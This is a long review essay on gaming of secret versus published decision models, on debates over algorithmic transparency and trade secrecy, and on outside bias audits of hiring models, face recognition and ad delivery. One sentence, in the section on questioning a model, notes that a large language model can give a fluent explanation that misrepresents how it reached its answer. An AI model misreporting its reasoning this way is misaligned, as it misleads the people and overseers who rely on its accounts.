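The theorem applies to pure gaming and to a decision-maker that does not know what people believe about its rule. A decision-maker that could predict people's estimate of the rule could design the rule around that estimate. Ghalme and colleagues also ran experiments on artificial data and a large set of loan requests. They found that the price of opacity could be quite large, and that secrecy could disproportionately harm people with few social connections, who presumably had fewer examples to learn from.

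### When the secret rule keeps changing

Many decision-makers revise their rules as they find mistakes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies a decision-maker that judges people one at a time and may change its rule after each person. People cannot see the current rule but know the earlier ones, much as university applicants may know last year's cut-off scores. They respond to a weighted average of the past rules, in which each round that passes multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

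Shao and colleagues proved that hiding the current rule, instead of making it public as in the standard model, can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ) or about k, depending on the case. Here k is the largest number of different starting points that people can make look the same. When γ = 0.9, the first factor is 10. In the college example, k is 11 because applicants with honest scores from 60 to 70 can all present a score of 70.

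Secrecy accounts for only part of this. The factor k appears even with a public rule if people who have no chance of acceptance change their features anyway, which the standard model assumes they don't do. Shao and colleagues argue that secrecy encourages these pointless changes because people cannot tell that they are pointless. The proof also assumes that some available rule would make no mistakes, so a decision-maker that knew this rule from the start could use it throughout, hidden or not, without error. The extra mistakes arise while the decision-maker is still searching for a good rule and people are responding to its old ones. They are also a worst case, so a typical decision-maker might make far fewer.

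### Unequal access to information

Secrecy can also misdirect people who are trying to improve. *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues, 2022) drops the assumption that every change people make is gaming. In its model, a decision-maker knows which features matter and chooses a hidden scoring rule to raise people's real quality as much as possible. Each group of people infers the rule from the features and scores of its own past applicants. If those applicants do not differ in some feature, the group cannot learn how much that feature counts toward the score, so its members, who are cautious, put no effort into it.

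One example in the paper has three features with true weights of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. One group can learn about the first and third features, and the other about the second and third. If the decision-maker scores people by the true weights, total improvement is 10/9, or about 1.11. If it gives all three features the same weight, 1/√3, total improvement rises to 2/√3, or about 1.15, because both groups can respond to the third feature. Even a benevolent decision-maker therefore has a reason to give a feature more than its true weight when more people can learn about it.

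More troublingly, a group's real quality can fall. Suppose members of one group can see that the rule rewards test scores, but not that it rewards work experience, and that studying takes time away from work. They may end up less qualified than they began, while the rule still does good overall because it helps another group. Bechavod and colleagues prove that every group improves if the groups face similar costs, or if they have very little information in common. In their model, publishing the rule would close the gap in knowledge but not the gap in costs, though they don't argue for or against publication.

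### Revealing part of a rule

A decision-maker can also publish partial information about its rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) models a setting in which people share the same beliefs about which rule is in use, the decision-maker knows these beliefs, and every change people make is gaming. The decision-maker may truthfully announce a smaller set of possible rules that includes its own.

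In one of their examples, people's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and those who start at 1.9 or above are qualified. Acceptance is worth 1, and raising a score by a full unit takes effort equal to 1. The decision-maker sets the bar at 2, the highest possible score. If it publishes this bar, everyone who starts at 1 or above climbs to 2, and only 55 percent of decisions are correct. If people instead think the bar is 1.8 with probability 90 percent and 2 with probability 10 percent, going from 1.8 to 2 adds only 10 percentage points to their chance of acceptance, which is worth 0.1. Only people who start at 1.9 or above can reach 2 with that little effort. They are accepted, everyone else stays below 2, and every decision is correct.

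People in this example already believed the bar was either 1.8 or 2, so saying nothing would work just as well as announcing those two values. Saying nothing can do worse if people also think the bar might be 1. Suppose they give a bar of 1 a probability of 50 percent, 1.8 a probability of 45 percent and 2 a probability of 5 percent. If the decision-maker says nothing, qualified people between 1.9 and 1.95 will skip the last step, and it will wrongly refuse them. If it truthfully rules out a bar of 1, it restores the original odds of nine to one for 1.8 over 2 and gets every decision right.

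This accuracy depends on people holding a mistaken belief that helps the decision-maker. The announcement is true, but it leaves them thinking that the bar is probably 1.8, so those who start between 0.9 and 1.8 make an effort to reach a bar that does not exist. The decision-maker must also know what people believe, and few real decision-makers could claim to know that.

*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) does not assume shared beliefs. The decision-maker announces a set of possible rules, within limits that a regulator imposes, and privately chooses one of them. People plan for the worst case, so they change their features only if the result would pass every rule in the set. For example, a firm might say that its coding interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Candidates who are good at only one of these must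 prepare for both or give up, while those good at both would pass either test.

The college could use the same method by keeping its bar at 60 and announcing only that it lies between 60 and 70. An applicant at 55 who plans for the worst assumes she needs 15 more points and does not try. The college is then exactly as accurate as it would be with a public bar of 70. Hikri and Rosenfeld likewise find that hiding only the pass mark has a limited effect. Hiding the weights of the features, or which of several rules will apply, can have a larger one. In some cases it makes decisions more accurate than they would be if nobody changed anything, because several simple rules together can sort people in ways that no single rule could.

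Hikri and Rosenfeld find that partial disclosure is generally the best policy for accuracy. Without the regulator's limits, a decision-maker could announce that it will use either a certain rule or its exact opposite. No change would then be safe, so nobody would make one. They tested their methods on simulated people, and real applicants might be less cautious. An applicant at 55 who was willing to gamble could move up to 60 for 0.5 and get in.

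Podimata notes that no single model of what people know about a rule has become standard. The choice matters because secrecy looks harmful in models where people guess badly and useful in models where they give up or guess in the decision-maker's favour. The theorems can show what a case for secrecy depends on, but they cannot predict how a particular lender's or employer's applicants will behave.

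### Four conditions for harmful gaming

Most of these models begin with features that people can change at a bearable cost. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that real decisions fit this description less often than decision-makers suggest. In a follow-up working draft, *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Transparency*, they list four conditions. Disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming only if all four hold:

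1. The proxy is a loose match for the quality that ideally would decide the matter, which leaves room to improve one without the other.
2. The disclosure concerns features that people can change.
3. Changing them is worth the cost.
4. The change improves the proxy without making the person more deserving.

People who learn that a model uses age cannot change their age, although some might be able to lie about it. Loan applicants learn little from being told that a lender considers income, because they would already have guessed it. If a law school announces a minimum score on its admission test, applicants will prepare for the test, but whether this is harmful depends on whether the preparation also makes them better law students. Even when some people game a rule, others may use the same information to correct the model's mistakes about them.

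The first condition is less reliable than the other three. In the college example, honest scores separated qualified from unqualified applicants perfectly, yet coaching could still get unqualified applicants over a bar of 60. Cofone and Strandburg justify the condition on the practical ground that a close correlation usually has some underlying cause that is hard to fake. This is plausible, but measuring a correlation while the rule is secret doesn't show whether the correlation will hold once the rule is published. Whether the third condition holds also depends on the person, as it did for the two groups of applicants.

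### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight directly measured the loss from disclosure in an experiment with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. They first reported it in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) and revised the analysis in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025).

The researchers modelled the experiment on digital credit, in which an app collects data on how people use their phones and a model turns the data into a credit score. In 2018 an estimated 27 percent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from lending money, so their app paid people based on its estimate of a personal trait, such as income or intelligence. It recorded more than 1,000 indicators, including calls, texts and battery use.

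In the first of the experiment's two stages, the researchers recorded ordinary phone use in some weeks and in others offered payments for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. This showed how easily people could change each behaviour. They estimated that the number of texts sent was about 14 times as easy to change as the number of calls made. Someone near the top of the range of gaming ability also found changes twice as easy as someone near the bottom.

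The researchers used these estimates to build a *robust* rule. In their model, a rule that pays β for each unit of a behaviour gives a person who changes it by d units a gain of βd, at a cost of ½cd². The best choice is d = β/c, so people change a behaviour more when it pays more and less when it is costly to change. If everyone had the same c, they would all shift by the same amount and the rule could subtract it. But c varies between people, so a high reading may reflect either the trait or a talent for gaming the rule. The robust rule therefore puts less weight on behaviours that people can change easily. For income, the ordinary rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the robust rule deducted 0.107 cents.

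In the second stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings in a week if the app predicted that they had a certain trait, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned the trait, whether the rule was ordinary or robust, and whether people could see it. Those who could see the rule received the formula in plain language and a calculator with sliders, according to the online appendix (2026). Everyone else learned only the trait. Each rule used at most three behaviours, and people who had seen a rule for a trait were never later given a hidden rule for the same trait.

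The measure of error was the typical gap (the root mean squared error) between what the app paid people and what it should have paid them given their actual trait:

| | Rule hidden | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rule | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23 percent (standard error 5.9 percentage points). The disclosed robust rule's error was only 9.3 percent higher than that of the hidden ordinary rule (standard error 4.2 points), compared with about 8 percent in the 2020 version. It was about 11 percent higher than when the robust rule itself was hidden. When both rules are disclosed, the robust rule's advantage is statistically significant across all traits together, but not for income alone.

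Many companies instead combine secrecy with regular retraining on new data. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this approach with invented figures that made gaming severe. The ordinary rule's squared error was 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people responded. Retraining reduced it to about 1,500, but the next retraining raised it back to about 4,200, because each retraining shifted weight to behaviours that people had not yet started to game. The robust rule's error was about 7. In a simulation based on the Kenyan data, retraining did much better and approached the robust rule's performance after about four rounds, but then began to worsen.

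The experiment was close to a worst case for disclosure under Cofone and Strandburg's conditions. Texts are easy to send or withhold, and sending more or fewer doesn't make anyone richer. Phone use was also a very weak proxy, explaining only about 3 percent of the variation in income or in intelligence. For those two traits, a rule that paid everyone the same amount would have been almost as accurate as the ordinary rule even without gaming, so a small rise in error could cancel everything the phone data contributed. A lender with better predictors might lose less accuracy from disclosure, or it might lose more because its data contributes more to begin with.

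The conditions also favoured secrecy, because participants had less than a week for each challenge and at most about $10 to gain. Those who could not see the rule mostly failed to guess it. Only 38.5 percent of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction that the rule rewarded, compared with 75.4 percent when the rule was disclosed. A real lender's applicants can keep trying. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a fraudster spent several months testing one lender's secret model with 30 SIM cards, worked out how it approved loans, and took $30,000 in a single day.

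## The arguments for and against opening algorithms

Gaming is only one objection to opening a decision model. Legal scholars were calling for more transparency in automated decisions by the early 1990s. The writers who have shaped the debate since then mostly reject both complete secrecy and complete publication, but they disagree about what outsiders need to see, what outsiders can learn from it, and whether disclosure does any good.

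### Secrecy as a shield for abuse

The law professor Frank Pasquale made the best-known case for opening algorithms in *The Black Box Society* (2015). He argues that companies use hidden software to decide who gets credit or work and which news people see, and that trade-secret law lets them refuse to explain it. Chander (2017), reviewing the book in *The Racist Algorithm?*, highlights Pasquale's comparison with the Ring of Gyges, which in Plato's *Republic* makes its wearer invisible and so tempts him to behave badly.

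Pasquale gives the example of search advertisements that hinted at an arrest record more often when the searched name was common among Black Americans. Someone might have programmed this on purpose, or the system might have learned it from which advertisements people clicked. Pasquale points out that outsiders can hardly tell which without access to the code and data.

Danielle Citron and Pasquale applied the argument to credit scores in *The Scored Society* (2014). In passages that Cofone and Strandburg quote, they argue that secret scoring makes it hard for people who feel wronged to press their case, and that companies cannot regulate themselves because their job is to process data efficiently, whether or not the result is fair. They would give the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, access to scoring systems, with biannual audits of most systems and more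 frequent checks on those with a troubling record. In his book, Pasquale likewise calls for making systems understandable to independent reviewers soon, and open to public examination over the coming decades.

Chander answers that opening a model may help a discriminatory company. If the bias comes from the training data, the rule may look neutral, and the company can cite it as proof of innocence. He adds that a rule may take too long to understand, and that even its designers may not fully understand it. Chander discloses that a Google research award supported related work of his, but his point about neutral-looking rules holds regardless of the funding. It is a stronger objection to publishing code than to Citron and Pasquale's proposal, since an auditor who could also see the data and target label would be more likely to find the bias.

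### Proof that the rules were followed

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Even if an agency published everything, a person could still wonder whether it had used the published rule in her case.

Lotteries show how a program can be misused even when its code is public. The US State Department gives out some visas by lottery. Suppose its program assigns every applicant a random number and the lowest numbers win. Anyone could read the code and find nothing wrong with it. But a corrupt official could run the program thousands of times in a few minutes and keep the run in which a friend won, and the result would look exactly like an honest one.

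Kroll and colleagues therefore want systems that can prove *procedural regularity*, which has four parts:

- The same rule produced every decision.
- The decision-maker fixed and recorded the rule before it knew whom the rule would affect.
- Anyone with the rule and the inputs can reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random inputs.

Two of the proposed tools come from cryptography. With a *cryptographic commitment*, the agency publishes a short string of characters computed from its rule and a secret key. The string reveals nothing about the rule, but the agency can't later produce a different rule that matches it. A *zero-knowledge proof* then lets an applicant verify that the committed rule, applied to her data, gives the decision she received, without showing her the rule. To prevent the agency from rerunning a lottery, the random numbers must also depend on something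 outside its control, such as a public dice roll held after it has published the commitment.

An earlier summary of the work, also called *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), describes the general idea in terms of *invariants*, facts about a system that hold for every input. Overseers decide which facts they need to know, and designers build the system so that overseers can check those facts even if the rest stays secret. Kroll and colleagues stress that this must happen during design, because tools added to a finished system are much weaker.

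They also acknowledge that a regular procedure can apply a bad rule. The hotel website that secretly weighted commissions could prove that it used the same formula for every offer. If a regulator demanded proof that commissions were not an input, the site could train its model to predict income instead and still pass.

In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) makes the most direct reply on discrimination. She argues that bias often has causes outside the code, which no technical guarantee can address. Kroll and colleagues had suggested that an employer whose model wrongly rates women as weak candidates could hire some applicants at random, see how they perform and update the model. Kim points out that this fails if biased supervisors judge the performance, or if the company measures physical strength for a job that mainly needs dexterity. Even accurate records will count against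 women if harassment holds them back at work. The company would also have to hide from supervisors which recruits it had chosen at random, and it might need a great many such recruits for a highly selective job.

However, Kim makes her opponents sound more hostile to transparency than they are. She quotes them as calling it "a naive solution", but they apply the phrase only to publishing code, inputs and outputs as a way to check procedural regularity. They say elsewhere that full or partial transparency can help in many cases.

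### Testing outcomes instead of design

Chander and Kim would both look first at what a model does to different groups. Chander would check whether Black people or women, for example, get statistically worse results given their relevant characteristics. If they do, the decision-maker should redesign the model or stop trusting it, even if nobody knows how the bias got in. His remedy, which he calls "algorithmic affirmative action", is to take race and sex into account during design, because a model that ignores them will reproduce the discrimination already in its data.

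One of his examples is the federal sentencing guidelines, some 600 pages of rules that anyone can read. Congress created a commission to write them in 1984, partly because judges with wide discretion were giving unequal sentences for similar crimes. The guidelines adopted a rule that it took 100 times as much powder cocaine as crack to reach the same sentencing threshold. Crack was more common among Black users. Publishing the guidelines did not prevent the resulting racial disparity, but it let critics identify the provision responsible.

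Chander thinks programmers seldom discriminate on purpose, because they have to spell out each step, colleagues review their work, and a leak or lawsuit could expose them. He doubted that a program would guess an applicant's race from a name such as Emily or Lakisha, since someone would have to teach it to. This argument is weaker now, because a large language model that reads whole CVs can pick up such associations from its training text without anyone intending it. That makes outcome tests more useful, since there may be no discriminatory line of code to find.

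Kroll and colleagues' main objection is that comparing inputs with outputs reveals very little about why a model treats people differently. Kim concedes this. An employer who learns that its model rejects too many women still has to work out whether to change the label, the records or the features. The tester also has to decide which characteristics are relevant, a difficult choice that the phrase "given their relevant characteristics" leaves unstated. If the tester counts managers' ratings as relevant and the managers were biased, the results may show no gap even though one remains in the hiring.

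Comparing groups also will not reveal a hidden motive that affects every group alike. Chander considers a list of US government investigations into Google, Twitter, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple, for conduct such as deceptive business practices and anti-competitive behaviour, and replies that these cases do not show intentional discrimination by race or sex. That is a fair answer about discrimination, but the investigations are still a good reason to worry about hidden motives.

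Scholars also disagree about what the law lets an employer do after finding bias. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters because almost all the promotions would have gone to white candidates. The Supreme Court ruled that this was discrimination. Kroll and colleagues took the case as a warning that the law may stop companies from correcting a model after they find bias. Kim reads it more narrowly. She argues that the firefighters had spent time and money preparing for an exam whose terms the city had announced, whereas an employer that changes its model for future applicants takes away nothing that anyone has already earned. In 2013 a federal appeals court accepted a similar distinction in a case about Buffalo's police department, which had replaced its promotion exam some years earlier. Kim's reading seems better, although she wrote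 before the Justice Department turned against the federal disparate-impact guidelines.

### Questioning a model

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) argues that models could make discrimination easier to prove. A manager who rejects a woman may lie about the reason or not know it. But an investigator with access to a model can change one feature of an application, run the model again and see whether the decision changes.

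People often confuse two programs: the *trainer*, which learns from past data, and the *screener* it produces, which scores new applicants. Nobody can predict what the screener will do just by reading its code, but an investigator can examine the data and objective given to the trainer. A gap between men and women might arise because the screener uses sex directly, because the objective disadvantages women, because the inputs omit something important, or because the training worked badly. It might also reflect unequal schooling or other disadvantages outside the process. The investigator can use the data and objective to test these explanations one by one, which is not possible with an outcome test alone.

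Kleinberg and colleagues also think that good records would justify letting a model use race in some cases. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race than the students deserve. A model trained on both race and later college grades can learn that these students do better than their letters suggest, and adjust its predictions. Without data on race, it will repeat the teachers' bias.

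All this depends on a legal duty to keep every component, including the training data, and make it available for examination. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

Even with full records, some questions would be hard to answer. Changing one feature reveals little if other features carry the same information. An investigator who changed the recorded sex on a CV but left in "women's chess club captain" could wrongly conclude that sex made no difference. The records would show which label a company chose but not necessarily why. Kleinberg and colleagues write that an algorithm has no ulterior motives, but the people who set its objective may have them, and they call these people the "Achilles' heel" of all algorithms. A large language model asked for its reasons can also give a fluent explanation that misrepresents how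 it reached its answer.

### Visibility without power, and uses that should not exist

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018) questions the ideal of transparency. One objection is that seeing how a system works achieves little if nobody who sees it has the power to change the system. Chander similarly argues that individuals may know what an algorithm does and still have no choice about whether to take part. If every large employer in a field used a model that penalised career gaps, an applicant with a gap could know about the penalty and still be unable to avoid it by applying to another large employer.

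Kroll and colleagues add that individuals make poor inspectors. Most cannot evaluate a computerised decision, and nobody can detect discrimination between groups from a single case. Someone who benefits when an official breaks the rules also has no reason to report the violation.

But people often need information before they can gain any power. An applicant who doesn't know that a model rejected her can't complain, find others in the same position or persuade a politician to act. The objection supports combining disclosure with a right of appeal and a regulator that can order changes more than it supports disclosing less.

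Wang and colleagues go further and argue that some models should not be used at all. They define *predictive optimization* as using machine learning to predict a person's future and making a decision about that person based on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, chose eight important applications, and found at least partial evidence that all seven of their objections applied to each one. They object, for example, that training data rarely match the people the model is used on, that nobody can predict social outcomes very accurately, and that a proper appeals process would use up much of the money the model was meant to save. Critics now usually have to prove harm, but Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should be presumed illegitimate unless their developers can show otherwise.

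Their example is an imaginary American state, "West Dakota", which drops its minimum driving age and licenses teenagers whom a model rates as safe. The state expects 15 percent fewer accidents among teenage drivers and 10 percent more licensed teenagers. But the model relies on wealth and neighbourhood, and its training data include nobody under 16. It also predicts speeding violations instead of accidents, which are too rare to predict. Families move to richer areas to improve their children's scores, and teenagers who fail cannot appeal effectively because nobody can tell them why they failed. Publishing the model would help with appeals, but it would not supply the missing data and would probably encourage more families to move.

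Another objection is that a good prediction does not settle what to do. Kleinberg, Ludwig and others had argued in an earlier paper that many policy problems resemble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where an accurate forecast is enough. Wang and colleagues found no such case among the applications they analysed. For example, if a court predicts that a defendant will miss a hearing, it could detain him, send him a reminder or pay his bus fare.

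The best reply is to ask what would replace the model. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an analysis of New York bail decisions in which a model could, in principle, have let judges jail 42 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. Black and Hispanic defendants would have gained most. Wang and colleagues accept that human judgement is noisy, costly and biased, but cite research in which simple formulas that people can work out by hand were about as accurate as machine learning on a range of tasks. Where a simple formula does about as well, a decision-maker can get most of the benefit from a rule that anyone can read. Otherwise, banning the model will do harm, much of it to people whom judges would jail unnecessarily.

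Requiring developers to justify a model is also a form of inspection, since they would have to show their evidence before using the model on anyone.

### The trade-secret defence

Companies argue that disclosure would let rivals copy a model without paying to develop it, and that fewer companies would then invest in good models. The argument is strongest for an accurate model that a company built at its own expense and sells in a competitive market. Cofone and Strandburg accept it in such cases, at least for a limited time, but they think it applies to far fewer models than companies claim.

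The argument that developers need secrecy to recover their costs is weak when taxpayers have already paid for development, whether an agency builds its own model or hires a company to build one to order. A vendor that sells the same ready-made product to many agencies has a better case for secrecy. Even Chander, who generally prefers outcome tests, thinks trade secrecy is an inadequate reason for a government to withhold how it made a decision that seriously affects someone's life. In 2016, however, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a proprietary risk score at sentencing, within limits, although the defendant objected that its secrecy prevented him from challenging it.

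Trade-secret law is also based on the assumption that most secrets eventually get out. A rival can buy a new machine, take it apart and learn how it works, which usually takes longer if the machine was difficult to invent. This link between effort and protection doesn't hold for decision models. Only the decision-maker sees all the decisions, and it often has the only copy of the data, which it may have collected cheaply as a by-product of its ordinary business. A lender could therefore keep a mediocre, inexpensive model secret for decades.

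Buyers may also be unable to judge a model even after using it. An employer, for example, never finds out how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job. Vendors then have less reason to compete on quality, and secrecy may protect bad products as well as good ones. Cofone and Strandburg call it "almost perverse" to keep an inaccurate model secret in order to encourage the development of more like it.

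Companies also have other ways to protect their work, such as patenting parts of a model, using copyright against direct copying of code, or benefiting from being first to market. If the law made every competitor disclose its algorithms, each company could check whether the others had copied its work.

Pasquale writes that there is "little evidence" that losing secrecy would reduce innovation. This does not show that innovation would be unaffected, and Cofone and Strandburg do not estimate how much investment would fall. Their case is strongest for information of little use to a rival, such as how often a model is wrong.

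### Staged disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg propose that every decision-maker in an important field first publish its error profile and the share of each group that it approves, and explain how it calculated these figures. The figures would not help anyone game or copy the model.

Strong disparities between groups, or a large imbalance between wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals, would then create a *rebuttable presumption* in favour of more disclosure. The decision-maker would have to justify the pattern, instead of critics having to prove misconduct. Some imbalances are justified, as when criminal courts would rather free ten guilty people than convict one innocent person. If the explanation is unconvincing, the decision-maker would have to reveal more. It might publish its data sources and objective, and show only an oversight body the details that people could game.

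The error profile matters because a model that is right 90 percent of the time overall can be right 97 percent of the time for group A and only 65 percent for group B, as in Cofone and Strandburg's example. The table applies these figures to 6,400 invented applicants. Half the applicants in each group are qualified, and there are as many wrongful refusals as wrongful approvals.

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
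|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 5,000 | 1,400 | 6,400 |
| Qualified | 2,500 | 700 | 3,200 |
| Wrongful refusals | 75 | 245 | 320 |
| Wrongful approvals | 75 | 245 | 320 |
| Share of decisions that are wrong | 3% | 35% | 10% |
| Share approved | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Group B makes up 22 percent of the applicants but receives 77 percent of the wrong decisions. The model rejects more than a third of Group B's qualified applicants. Yet it approves half of each group, so a comparison of approval rates, such as the four-fifths rule, would show no disparity.

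The opposite can happen when the labels are biased. The model that copied managers' judgements had error rates that looked perfect, but its approval rates were unequal. Publishing both sets of figures would therefore reveal more bias than publishing either alone.

A decision-maker may object that it doesn't know its error rates. Cofone and Strandburg reply that a company that cannot say how often an important model is wrong has already failed a minimum standard, and that regulators might reasonably ban the model until the company can. Unequal approval rates alone could also trigger the presumption. A harder problem is that companies would calculate their own figures and could choose test cases that make their models look better. Publishing the method helps only if someone competent checks it. Cofone and Strandburg leave thresholds, such as how large a disparity counts as "strong", to expert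 and political judgement in each field.

### Three questions of fact

Much of the disagreement is about questions that need evidence to settle, such as whether inspectors can find a system's faults. Pasquale's proposals and those of Kleinberg and colleagues work only if inspectors can, while Kroll and colleagues doubt that even experts can learn much from reading code. The answer probably depends on the fault. Approval rates can reveal an unequal outcome, but an inspector may need internal emails to show why a company chose a profitable target label.

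Another question is whether people act on what they see. An applicant might contest a refusal, a doctor might overrule bad advice, and a regulator might open a case. They might also ignore the information, misunderstand it, or trust the system more because its maker seems open. Cofone and Strandburg assume that disclosure to the public or an oversight body leads to accountability, but admit that ensuring this is a complex problem of its own.

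Finally, exposing a problem may not lead a company to fix it. A United Nations campaign publicised the sexist endings that Google's search box suggested for "women should". According to Chander, Google responded by switching off suggestions for that phrase and for "men should", which removed the embarrassing results but left the rest of the system unchanged. When critics accused Facebook of favouring liberal stories in its list of trending news, the company fired the human editors and let an algorithm choose the stories. Chander cites an Ars Technica headline reporting that the algorithm immediately posted fake news.

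## Tests of deployed systems from outside

Anyone who can use a system can usually test, without its maker's help, whether it treats groups differently. Kim links the outcome test to field experiments on human discrimination in settings such as car sales and restaurant hiring. In the best known of these experiments, published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs under distinctively white or Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that the white names received 50 percent more callbacks.

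Researchers test software in much the same way. In a *matched-input test*, they submit the same case twice and change only a protected trait or something that signals it, such as a name. They don't need to know the right decision, because otherwise identical cases should be treated alike. In a *balanced-sample test*, they collect cases with known answers, include enough from every group, and compare error rates between groups. This test suits questions with a clear answer, such as whether two photographs show the same person.

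Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, writes the matched-input test as

Δ = s(x) − s(x′),

where s(x) is the score of an application and s(x′) is its score after the tester has set the protected trait and its known proxies to the values of the favoured group. A negative Δ means that the trait lowered the score. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the trait changed the decision. The test takes two queries per application and no access to the code.

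### A comparison with its margin of error

Gao and colleagues tested 14 language models on 6,006 entry-level American job postings. For each posting they made four pairs of candidates with the same education, work history, age and sex, one with a distinctively white name and one with a distinctively Black name. They told the model to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to a phone interview. The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave these answers:

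| | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same answer for both candidates | 22,628 |
| Yes only for the white name | 953 |
| Yes only for the Black name | 443 |
| Total | 24,024 |

Only the split pairs affect the gap, which is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Chance could produce some imbalance between the two kinds of split. With b and c for the two split counts and n for the total, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

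1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n,

which here comes to 0.30 points. The true gap therefore probably lies between about 1.8 and 2.4 points. Gao and colleagues reached almost exactly the same range with a method that allows for the four pairs sharing a posting.

A small test could easily have missed this. With 240 pairs and similar rates, about 10 pairs would have split one way and 4 the other. The gap would have been 2.5 points with a margin of error of 3.0 points, so the researchers could not have ruled out equal treatment.

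The 2.12-point gap looks small or large depending on the comparison. GPT-3.5-turbo approved 91 percent of candidates, or roughly 92 percent of those with white names and 90 percent of those with Black names. The ratio of 0.98 easily passes the four-fifths rule. But the model rejected candidates with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names. The gap is also larger than the 1.6 points economists found among human recruiters after sending about 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies.

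### Face analysis

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known balanced-sample test, examined commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. In two standard collections of test photographs, 79.6 and 86.2 percent of the people were lighter-skinned, so a program could fail on darker faces and still score well. For example, a program that misclassifies 1 percent of lighter faces and 20 percent of darker ones would have an error rate of 3.6 percent on the second collection but 10.5 percent on a balanced one.

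Buolamwini and Gebru balanced their own test set by sex and skin type. According to the summary in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), the programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but misclassified darker-skinned women at rates above 30 percent. Looking at sex or skin type alone would have understated the problem, because the errors were concentrated among darker-skinned women. The companies named in the study later narrowed these gaps considerably, so its figures do not describe their present products.

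Newer tests still find large differences in other systems. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three sex classifiers on computer-generated faces. Two of them were right about at least 98.5 percent of the male faces. But on images from one older generator, one of these two recognised only 11.3 percent of "unhappy" female faces as female, compared with 68.7 percent of "happy" ones. This is weaker evidence than a test on photographs, because a generated face's sex is known only from the prompt. The generator may have caused some of the errors, since it could have drawn a man when asked for an unhappy woman.

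A British test concerns a system with more serious consequences. Police forces compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the search software, which Biometric Update's *UK oversight bodies seek clarity on facial recognition bias, cooperation on governance* identifies as a product of the company Cognitec. The laboratory measured how often a search returned a false match. A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on AI failures, gives its results for a "lower setting" of the software:

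| Person searched for | Searches with a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

At this setting, 10,000 searches per group would produce about 4 false matches for white people and 990 for Black women. A match is only a lead for an officer to check, but a false one can put an innocent person under suspicion.

The threshold was partly a choice. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, by Wilding and Boffey, reports that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. According to another report in the AI Incident Database, the Home Office says it has since bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias. That claim means little without the size of the test, because almost any gap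 will be statistically insignificant in a small enough sample.

The public could not have run this test, because they cannot search the police database. Even Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), learned of the bias only in late November 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called it disappointing that nobody had told the ICO earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

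### Who sees an advertisement

Facebook lets researchers buy advertisements like any other customer, which makes its advertising system much easier to test. An advertiser chooses an audience, and the platform then decides which members of it see the ad, a step called *ad delivery*. When the US housing department sued Facebook in 2019, the company replied that the department had "no evidence" that ad delivery contributed to discrimination.

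Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, supplied some. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads and gave Facebook the same target audience for ads with different content. Facebook does not report the race of the people who see an ad, so researchers in this field build audiences from public voter records and infer race from where the viewers live. When Ali and colleagues asked for as many clicks as possible, the audiences for their job ads diverged widely:

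| Job advertised | Most skewed audience |
|---|---|
| Lumber industry | 90% male, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier | 85% female |
| Taxi company | 75% Black |

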